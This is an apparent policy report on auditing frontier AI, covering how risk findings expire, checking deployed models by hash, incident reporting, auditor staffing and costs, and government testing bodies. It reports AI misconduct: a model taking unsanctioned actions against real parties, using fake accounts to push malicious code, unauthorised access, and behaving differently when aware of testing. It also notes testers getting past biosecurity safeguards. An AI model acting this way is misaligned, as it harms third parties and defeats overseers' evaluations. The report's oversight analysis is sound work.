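Anthropic had responded more substantially to an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) examined the claim in Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR criticised a staff survey for its small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, but would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It also reviewed a revised version and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly.

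A headline that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but misleading for both reviews. Auditors should give separate verdicts in their reports on a company's conclusion and on the argument for it, because the company is likely to reuse the argument for its next model, for which the conclusion may no longer be true.

### Why a finding expires

A low-risk finding that depends on a model's limited capabilities becomes doubtful when a more capable model arrives. METR published its evaluations of Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 on 9 June, 1 September and 9 November 2026, at intervals of about 12 and 10 weeks. METR (2026) considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the previous model on tasks with verifiable results. Its observations about Mythos 5.2 dated from 23 September, 47 days before publication. By then, METR was directing readers to a newer assessment that it had published four days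 earlier and that drew on much more internal information.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every finding state the conditions under which it is valid, and lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. Auditors could limit a finding to a period or a scope. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four companies' internal use of AI agents, covers only 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic instead claimed that its 2025 pilot report applied to future models within a specified scope, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A finding limited to a fixed period is clear but soon out of date. One limited by scope can remain useful for longer, but someone has to decide whether each new model falls within that scope, and the company has an interest in saying that it does.

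The right interval depends on how quickly the thing under audit changes. Brundage and colleagues recommend periodic deep assessments of slow-moving matters such as governance, reviews after major events, and continuous automated monitoring of behaviour in use. A practical schedule might look like this:

| Subject | Regular check | Reasons for an earlier check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and safety culture | Yearly | New owners or safety leadership; a serious breach of the company's own rules |
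| Model | At each release, including releases to staff only | Further training; new tools that make it more capable; a published way around its safeguards |
| Behaviour in use | Continuously | New prompts, filters or routing; a new group of users; a sudden change in refusals or complaints |

Deployed systems can follow a simpler version of the schedule, such as the quarterly retesting that the private standard AIUC-1 requires. A hiring tool also needs a new audit if its vendor changes the underlying model or if the employer starts using it for a different kind of job, since the old results came from different software or different applicants.

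Auditors should also run a new audit when old evidence turns out to be wrong. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report (2026)*, a commentary on the report, Anthropic retroactively worsened an earlier risk rating after it discovered the eleven-month gap in the filters on its feedback platforms. The product hasn't changed in such cases, so a scheme that requires audits only for new releases would miss the problem. The auditor's contract should require the company to report such discoveries within days, and let the auditor withdraw the finding if the company doesn't.

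Companies can save time by assessing only what has changed since the last model. Anthropic did this for alignment risk in its Mythos 5.2 system card, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes as an update "as a delta". This is reasonable for a small change, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over to each update. A full review every year would limit how long such mistakes last.

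### Checking that the audited model is the one in use

An auditor who has access to the company's servers can check whether the system has changed since the audit by comparing hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash, and changing even one number in the file almost certainly changes the hash. During the audit, the auditor records the hashes of the model's weights, its standing instructions and the settings of its filters, and later compares them with hashes from the servers that handle users' requests. The company could supply the old hashes while running something else, so the strongest version of this check uses hashes that the chips themselves sign, as in a secure enclave.

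A different hash proves that something has changed, but the change may not matter. A compressed version of the model, for instance, may behave almost the same. The auditor can check by repeating part of the original test. Suppose the audited model refused 95% of 1,000 borderline requests and the deployed one refuses 92%. The margin of error on this 3-point difference is about 2 percentage points at 95% confidence, so the safeguards have probably become weaker.

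These requests should come from ordinary accounts, because a company that recognises the auditor's account could send that account's requests to the audited version. They should also cover every route customers use to reach the model. Even then, repeating a test will probably miss a change that affects only a few users or rare requests. The hashes could reveal such a change.

An employer with a hiring tool usually can't inspect the underlying model's files. But it can keep a few hundred old applications, run them through the tool every month and ask the vendor to explain any systematic change in the scores. This costs very little and detects a change of model even if the vendor didn't know about it.

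### Incident reporting

Incidents in real use are evidence of whether the earlier judgement was right, and one incident can change that judgement far more than a year without any. Suppose, in the same invented cyberattack model, that the analyst thinks a rate of 0.05 attacks a year is ten times as likely to be correct as a rate of 0.5. If an attack happens in the first year, the two rates become almost equally likely, because the chance of an attack that year is 39% at the higher rate and only 5% at the lower one. If the year passes without an attack, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise only from 10 to 1 to about 16 to 1.

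California's Senate Bill 53 and the EU's AI Act both require developers to report serious incidents:

| Rules | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| AI Act, high-risk systems, once those rules apply | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
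| AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |

The deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they don't help if nobody is looking for incidents. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access show how long discovery can take. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other cases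 of similar severity.

Legal definitions also leave out many near misses. SB 53 covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from the catastrophic risks that the law defines. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model that breaks into a stranger's computer without hurting anyone would often not be covered. Such cases help auditors because they reveal a weakness before it causes a disaster.

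### What incident databases can show

Public collections of incident reports, such as the AI Incident Database, draw largely on news reports. They can show that a kind of failure happens outside the laboratory. Auditors can use them to write new tests or to look for the same fault at other companies. An entry can also refute a safety case that assumed the failure was impossible.

Incident databases can't show how common a failure is, because they don't record how often people used the system without trouble. A popular product may have more entries than a dangerous one because more journalists use it. Even a full count can mislead if the conditions were unusual. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of UK AISI's 43 test runs, or 21%. But the testers had given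 it internet access and a hacking challenge and switched off its cyber safeguards, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary customers.

The cause of an incident can also remain in dispute after everyone agrees on the facts. In one of those runs, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of being tested explains this, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Test awareness is a plausible explanation. Anthropic's own analysis linked it to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, as cheema notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). Cheema criticises the company for offering little or no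 estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A company's first explanation may not last either. According to a critic's list reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration rather than evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that position. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and also to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An incident database that keeps only the first explanation would steer auditors towards improving the test environment, when the later explanation also casts doubt on the model.

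Official incident reports could be more complete than news stories, but outsiders will see little of them. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised and aggregated yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. An auditor won't be able to use this summary to check a particular company's safety case, and will have to ask the company for the original reports.

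## Staff, pay and cost

Keeping a risk judgement up to date takes people who can test models, question company staff and investigate incidents. Few people can do more than one or two of these jobs well, so audits require teams, and the number of teams limits how many audits a country can carry out.

### One audit team

Brundage and colleagues say frontier auditors need deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialists in subjects such as biological weapons. If no single organisation has all of this, a lead auditor should hire subcontractors and take responsibility for the whole audit. For example, a large professional services firm could manage the work and bring in a specialist AI evaluator for the tests.

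Public bodies recruit a similar mix. The British AI Security Institute's vacancy *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026, was for an expert on AI models used in biology. The European Commission lists technology specialists, lawyers, policy specialists and economists among the staff of its AI Office.

An illustrative team for a six-week frontier audit at the lowest assurance level might look like this:

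| Role | Main work | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Lead auditor | Agrees the scope and criteria, interviews company staff, decides on the conclusions and signs the report | 30 |
| Two machine-learning engineers | Build test environments, elicit the model's best performance, run the tests and read transcripts | 60 |
| Security specialist | Attacks the safeguards and examines how the company protects the model's weights | 30 |
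| Biologist or chemist | Writes tasks and grading rubrics, and marks a sample of answers | 20 |
| Statistician | Sets sample sizes, measures the AI graders' error rates and calculates margins of error | 15 |
| Specialist in the field of use | Judges what a result would mean in practice, for example for people who defend networks | 15 |
| Lawyer | Negotiates access and confidentiality, and reviews redactions | 10 |
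| Total | | 180 |

In the first week, the lead auditor and the lawyer settle the terms while the engineers check that their access works. The subject specialists write or choose tasks in the second week, and the engineers try them out on a small scale. The full tests, the attacks on the safeguards and the interviews take the third and fourth weeks. In the fifth week, the engineers and specialists read transcripts while the statistician works out what conclusions the results can support. The lead auditor then drafts the report and gives the company a chance to correct factual errors.

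Several teams could share a biologist who is needed for only 20 days. But companies often move release dates, and if a model arrives two weeks late, the biologist may already be working on another audit.

Auditing a hiring tool takes a much smaller team. A data analyst and someone who knows recruitment could do most of the work, with a day or two of advice from an employment lawyer.

### What a national testing centre would cost

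In spring 2026, IFP estimated what the American testing centre, now CAISSI, would need in order to do every task it has under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. IFP started from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employment. This gives about $350,000 a year per technical employee.

IFP then divided the centre's duties into four workstreams, which together cost $52 million. It added support staff, 10% for other overheads, and then a further 10% for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. The total comes to as much as $84 million a year. IFP's summary gives no headcount or compute budget, but working backwards from the total gives an approximate figure for each:

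84 / (1.10 × 1.18) = $64.7 million for staff

| Item | Annual cost | Staff (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Leadership, operations and other support | $12.7 million (derived) | 36 |
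| Other overheads | $6.5 million (derived) | |
| Contracts and grants | $7.1 million (derived) | |
| Compute | $5.7 million (derived) | |
| Total | Up to $84 million | 184 |

The derived figures imply one support employee for every four people in the workstreams, whereas IFP cites ratios of one to six and one to ten. Those ratios would give a total of $74–79 million, so the $84 million probably includes something extra. IFP also applies the same salary to everyone, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers.

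IFP's minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, which by the same calculation would cover about 57 people and $1.8 million of compute. It could run basic tests of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks and write baseline standards, but would have little time to work with industry or foreign partners.

The larger budget assumes that tests will last for many years before they need major updates, freeing the people who build them for other work. This looks optimistic, because frontier models have been outgrowing tests much faster than that. If the centre has to replace its hardest tests every year, many of those 70 developers will never be free for other work. IFP does expect other agencies to share some of the work, particularly on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

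### Whether the compute budget is enough

The $5.7 million derived for compute would easily pay for short tests. The Cybench hacking test described in the section on testing used at most 2.5 million tokens in each of 400 attempts, for a total of at most 1 billion. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, 1 billion tokens would cost $10,000.

Long agent tests are far more expensive. If evaluators gave an agent 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each and 100 million tokens per attempt, the test would use 200 billion tokens and cost $2 million. The whole year's budget would cover fewer than three such tests, with nothing left for trial runs, AI graders or comparisons between versions of a model.

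The evaluators could save most of the money by trying each task once. That would cost $200,000 and, with the correlation assumed in the section on testing, still give more than half the effective sample. The budget would then cover 28 tests a year. But evaluators need repeated attempts to find out whether a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

The AI Security Institute has priority access to British public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. It can use them to run open-weight models, which anyone can download. But a closed model normally stays on servers that its developer controls or has approved, so testers have to buy access or persuade the developer to provide it for free.

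OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in free model credits to the new AI Biosecurity Lab, a British body separate from UK AISI, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is more than three times what the government had planned to spend on UK AISI in a year. A testing body that relied on credits of this size would depend on the companies it tests, so it would be wise to get them under a long contract that prevents a company from cutting them off after a bad result.

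### Actual budgets and staff

CAISSI has much less money than even IFP's minimal version would need. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. IFP's earlier figure for the 2026 financial year was higher, at about $15 million, because it included part of a temporary loan from a federal technology fund. The administration asked Congress for $27 million for 2027, but prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which greatly increased what AI could do in cyberattacks.

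| Body | Annual budget | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | $10 million | About 22 at IFP's costs (derived) |
| UK AISI | £66 million in 2025/26; £60 million planned for each of the next four years, before an extra £120 million | More than 100 technical staff |
| EU AI Office, safety unit | No separate figure | 36 to just over 40 |

The British plan comes from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025), which intended the £60 million a year to maintain the institute's current operations. In October 2026 the government announced the additional £120 million. If the government spreads that money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute will have £100 million a year in total.

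Dividing £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, but much of the money goes to the institute's policy and operations teams, computing and outside researchers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the institute's total staff at roughly 100, while the institute counts more than 100 in technical jobs alone.

Staff counts for the EU's safety unit also vary. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that the unit had over 40 of the AI Office's more than 140 staff, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Next Web reported 36 in August 2026. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

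The AI Office's safety unit and its regulation and compliance unit together employ 71 people, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two during 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The research group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports.

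Testing a model takes about the same work in a large country as in a small one, so a testing body's needs depend much less on the country's size than on the number of frontier developers and models. By that measure, the United States and Britain have similar needs. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as Britain does, but that share is a poor guide to what the centre needs.

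### Government and industry pay

American testers could earn far more in industry. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal civil servants, had a maximum salary of $195,200 in 2025. Median pay for software engineers at leading AI companies is over $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration. Paying the 148 people in IFP's four workstreams that much would add at least $45 million a year to the $84 million budget.

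Bonuses do little to close the gap with industry pay. An agency can add 25% to a salary, which raises the maximum to $244,000. With special approval it can add 50%, but total pay is then capped at $250,600, so an engineer would still earn half the industry median. Officials can exceed the cap for a few jobs through "critical position pay", and NIST has separate scales for senior scientists and specialists.

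Secondments let an agency borrow staff instead of hiring them. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can temporarily take on people from universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres, and share the cost with their employer. This programme excludes AI companies, but a Pentagon scheme allows exchanges with private companies. The America First Policy Institute wants to extend the Pentagon scheme across the government.

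The US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, recruits cohorts of 1,000 technologists for one or two years in government. It attracted more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. A posting this short is suitable for building a test, but someone who joined an audit at the third assurance level would probably leave before the audit ended.

The America First Policy Institute also proposes a reserve of technologists who would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private-sector jobs. This would bring in recent knowledge at low cost. However, a reservist whose main employer was an AI company would have a conflict of interest when testing that company's model or a rival's.

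Many of the best candidates own shares in AI companies, and federal ethics rules may require them to sell most of these before they start. Private auditors have a similar problem, because former employees of privately held companies may be unable to sell their shares quickly. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose their holdings. A stricter rule might leave too few qualified people.

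Britain has changed its pay rules rather than relying mainly on temporary staff. Most offers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Expression of Interest*, a call for technical staff. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605 and a technical allowance adds £70,395. The government's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. At $1.33 to the pound, £145,000 is about $193,000, nearly the same as the American limit.

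The institute has recruited well despite paying far less than industry. It offers early access to unreleased models, freedom to publish and influence over how companies deploy their systems, which some researchers value more than money. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, the EU office has had trouble hiring but has still attracted some leading technical people to its safety unit. Pay is probably a bigger obstacle for mid-career engineers than for academics, who would often give up less.

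Security vetting also slows recruitment. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. But the clearances that some of those jobs need usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest clearance usually requires ten. A foreign expert on biological weapons might start testing public models at once but wait years to see the intelligence that would help interpret the results.

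Contractors can fill some gaps, and IFP sets aside 10% of the centre's costs for contracts and grants. But contractors may take their knowledge with them when they leave. A centre that contracts out its hardest tests may end up with nobody who can tell whether the contractor did them properly.

### The price of a frontier audit

Brundage and colleagues estimate that private audits cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the lowest of their four assurance levels, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. They attach "very high uncertainty" to all the figures, so a government could use them for a first budget but shouldn't rely on them to set fees.

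As a rough check, the illustrative six-week team's 180 person-days would cost about $316,000, or about $1,760 per day, at IFP's employment costs and 200 working days a year. That is near the bottom of the range for the lowest level. If a private firm paid $500,000 salaries and its other costs rose in proportion, the same work would cost $810,000. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether auditors have to match AI companies' pay.

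A developer that releases five models a year and has each audited at the lowest level would pay $1.5 million to $3 million a year. If all six companies in the White House accord did the same, the total would be $9 million to $18 million. These sums are small for such companies, and even a laboratory at the $500 million revenue threshold would spend only 0.2% of its revenue on a $1 million audit. Frontier developers can therefore afford audits, but people who can do them are scarce.

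Universities are the most obvious place to find more auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that doctoral students, postdocs and professors have many of the technical skills needed, and that some would welcome the income and experience. They would need training in how to document evidence and handle a company's secrets. They would learn this by working as subcontractors on audits, if the lead auditor had time to supervise them.

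### How many auditors ordinary products would need

Deployed systems need many more auditors, though with less unusual skills. A simple formula gives the number:

auditors = systems × audits per year × person-days per audit / working days per auditor

Suppose a country has 20,000 AI products that need an audit once a year. If each audit takes 20 person-days and an auditor works 200 days a year, the country needs 2,000 auditors. These inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes in proportion to each of them:

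| Change to one input | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2,000 |
| 50,000 systems | 5,000 |
| 5 person-days per audit | 500 |
| 40 person-days per audit | 4,000 |
| One audit every three years | 667 |
| Audits of only the riskiest tenth of systems | 200 |
| 140 days a year left for audits after training, travel and administration | 2,857 |

If each auditor cost $200,000 a year, the basic scheme would cost $400 million a year, or $20,000 per audit. A vendor with $5 million in sales could easily pay that, but it would take 40% of revenue from a vendor with $50,000 in sales. Small vendors would probably leave the market or try to stay off the register.

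Legal deadlines can make the shortage worse than the yearly average. If a new law required all 20,000 first audits within six months, the country would need 4,000 auditors for that period and have work for only half of them afterwards. Phasing in the requirement by sector would avoid this and let auditors learn from the first sector before starting on the next.

The total also doesn't show shortages in particular professions. If 2,000 of the products are medical and each audit takes five days of a doctor's time, the country needs the equivalent of 50 full-time doctors for this work. Extra data analysts wouldn't make up for missing doctors, so officials should do the calculation separately for each profession.

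### What automation can save

Automation saves time only on tasks that software can do. Suppose auditors spend 8 of the 20 days running tests and analysing results, and the other 12 agreeing the scope, reading documents, interviewing people and writing the report. If software cuts the 8 days by 90%, the audit still takes 12.8 days, and the country still needs 1,280 auditors. Even if this work took no time, the country would need 1,200.

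AI models can also read documents, compare them with the vendor's claims and draft much of the report. If this halves the other 12 days, the number falls to 680. Somebody must still check the AI's work, especially when it finds nothing wrong, because a missed problem leaves no trace in the report. An auditor should avoid relying on a model from the company under audit.

Cheaper audits may lead authorities to ask for more of them. If the 12.8-day audit came with four automated checks a year, and answering the questions raised by each check took half a day, the country would need 1,480 auditors instead of 1,280. Brundage and colleagues expect a similar effect in audits of frontier AI, where automation could reduce the cost of an audit but rising stakes may give auditors good reason to spend the savings on more computing power for tests.

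Sharing evidence could save more than automated testing. Suppose the 20,000 systems are really 4,000 different tools, each used by five organisations. Auditors could spend 12 days on each tool and 3 days on each organisation's settings and data:

(4,000 × 12 + 20,000 × 3) / 200 = 540 auditors

That is about a quarter of the original number, before any automation. The saving depends on vendors letting auditors share results with customers, and on each customer using the tool much as the vendor tested it. A mistake in the shared part would also affect all five organisations, so it would make sense to assign the most experienced auditors to the tools with the most users.

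## Government testing bodies

Governments employ some of the few people who can test a frontier model, and they compete with private auditors for the rest. A public testing body has advantages that private firms cannot get, but politicians can remove its director or stop it from publishing. In 2026, the American centre lost two directors and its permission to publish.

### What a public body can do that a firm can't

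Judging some dangers requires classified knowledge. If a model gives a detailed answer about the design of a nuclear weapon, a physicist without a security clearance might see that the answer is competent, but not whether it contains the step that other countries' weapons programmes have failed to work out. A government can test the model on classified questions and have weapons scientists with clearances mark the answers. Private contractors can hold clearances too, but the government decides who gets one and what they may read.

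A public body can also have a legal right to information, whereas a private auditor sees only what its contract allows. But most government AI testers have no such right and depend on the developer's consent, much as private evaluators do. The EU's AI Office is the main exception.

The third advantage is a mandate. An auditor can report that a company kept its promises, or that a model gives real help with cyberattacks, but has no authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. ABC News compares government testing bodies with the US car safety agency, which runs cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. That agency can buy its test cars from a dealer, but a body that wants to test an AI model before release needs the developer's cooperation or a law requiring access.

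### The American centre

The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, which writes technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. The institute relied on agreements with AI companies, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic became the first to promise it early access to their models. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and focused it more on national security and foreign competition. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026.

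In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had been a researcher. Many people who can test frontier models learned how at a frontier developer, so a government that holds a former employer against candidates will have few to choose from.

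Chris Fall took over as director. On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The agreements allow tests in classified environments, and experts from across the government can take part through a task force called TRAINS. Transformer reports that the Commerce Department removed details of the three agreements from its website later that month without explanation.

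On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave much of the work on cyber risks to other agencies. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring how good advanced models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The federal reviews are voluntary for companies, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

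The administration also stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that month. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter to two White House officials (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let the centre publish as much as possible. He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. The risk of helping attackers would justify redactions, or a short public verdict with a classified annex, but not a complete ban on publication.

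The centre had little say in the biggest decisions of the summer, and no official or company was legally required to act on its findings. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT 5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle between the president's advisers and business leaders, although the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline and Fall reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities.

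The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell which models the government expected to test, what results would worry it, or what a company had agreed to do about a bad result.

Fall had resigned by the autumn, the head of NIST was acting director, and the centre had its present name, CAISSI. In October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who were also the recipients of Budd's letter. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that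 the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices.

### Two readings of the move

Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders should be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

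The events of the summer partly support the second reading. The centre tested an important model from within the Commerce Department, and hardly anyone with power acted on the result. Officials who work near the president's advisers might at least be present when decisions are made.

The timing is less reassuring, because White House involvement preceded the ban on publication. According to Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months before the October report, around April, and the ban came in June. This doesn't show who ordered the ban. Both readings could be true, because the centre could gain influence inside the government while the public learns less from it.

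The best way to show how officials use the centre's advice would be to publish its conclusions, even briefly, so that outsiders could compare them with what the government then did. As long as the centre publishes nothing, nobody outside can tell whether officials follow its advice, ignore it or rewrite it.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British institute grew out of a government task force in November 2023 and is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It studies the risks of advanced AI, tests models and advises the government. It isn't a regulator, so it can't demand access to a model or stop a release. Anthropic therefore faced no legal consequence when it refused in September to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

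By December 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 frontier models. It publishes research papers, its Inspect software and reports on trends across models. Repeated access lets it measure how safeguards change from one model to the next. It found in 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to discover a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

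The public often learns a model's test results from the developer's own system card. Transformer notes that the cards for GPT 5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found. This suggests that the British testers were more effective, although the American centre may have reported its findings privately or in classified form.

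The British institute is also close to government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre and contributes to regulators' work. It has continued to publish, so such ties need not end publication. British ministers may find openness easier, though, because most leading developers are American and an embarrassing report would do less damage to British industry.

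### The EU AI Office

The AI Office can legally require developers to cooperate, while the British and American testing bodies can only request it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. A case could start with an alert from the scientific panel, independent experts who advise the office. The office can discuss the concern with the developer, and the Commission can then formally demand documents. If the office then evaluates the model, it can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

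A developer that withholds information, supplies misleading information or refuses access for an evaluation risks the same fine as one that breaks the rules themselves, even if the evaluation would have found no violation. The Commission will probably demand documents more often than it tests models, since testing requires far more specialists. It has held these powers for only four months, so there is little experience of how a disputed evaluation would go or how long a company could delay one in court.

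The office buys much of its technical help from outside. In 2025 the Commission issued a tender worth about €9 million for work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and wider social risks, and for software to test AI agents. Appointing outside experts for an evaluation also avoids the delays of public recruitment, but there are so few qualified evaluators that some will have worked for the developer under investigation. The office would have to check for conflicts of interest before each case, and it needs enough expertise of its own to notice a weak test.

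### Asian bodies and joint tests

China tests more models before launch than any Western country does, but mainly for different risks. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service. Under technical requirements issued in 2024, companies must keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of answers must be acceptable. The risks include political content that the state forbids, discrimination, and infringement of privacy or copyright. Officials from the internet regulator also question the models directly. The questions mostly concern what a model says to ordinary users, so a model could do well on these tests and still be able to help with a serious cyberattack.

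Japan's institute, founded in February 2024 within a public IT agency, has concentrated on evaluation and red-teaming guidance that companies can apply themselves. South Korea's institute, which opened in November 2024 at a state electronics research laboratory, contributes to international tests. Singapore's is based at a university and has specialised in agents and in how models behave in Asian languages and cultures. India's, announced in January 2025, is closer to a research programme than to an inspectorate. It is a network of universities and other partners that develops tools for purposes such as detecting deepfakes and reducing bias.

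Ten governments, not including China's, cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In the first joint test, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same evaluations on Meta's Llama 3.1 and learned how much small differences in method changed the scores. A second test covered two models in ten languages, including Cantonese and Kiswahili. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker in languages other than English, and people who spoke the language had to check the AI graders' work. In 2025 the members went on to test AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information.

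These exercises used models that anyone can download, so no member needed a developer's permission or had to share confidential information. They are useful for agreeing on testing methods and finding faults that one country's testers would miss. They don't give a small country access to the most capable unreleased models, and no member has to act on the results.

### Proposals before Congress

Four American proposals would change the centre itself or a regulator's powers. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes the least ambitious, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the other three.

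| Proposal | Who would examine models | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The centre, with the developer's consent | No new power |
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | Private organisations independent of the developer | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Private organisations independent of the developer | No release of an advanced model without government approval |
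| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Binding safety standards; power to block a release; limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish the centre in law, so that an administration could no longer abolish it or reassign its duties on its own. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum insufficient but withdrew amendments to raise it to $100 million and to remove a cap on the number of technical experts.

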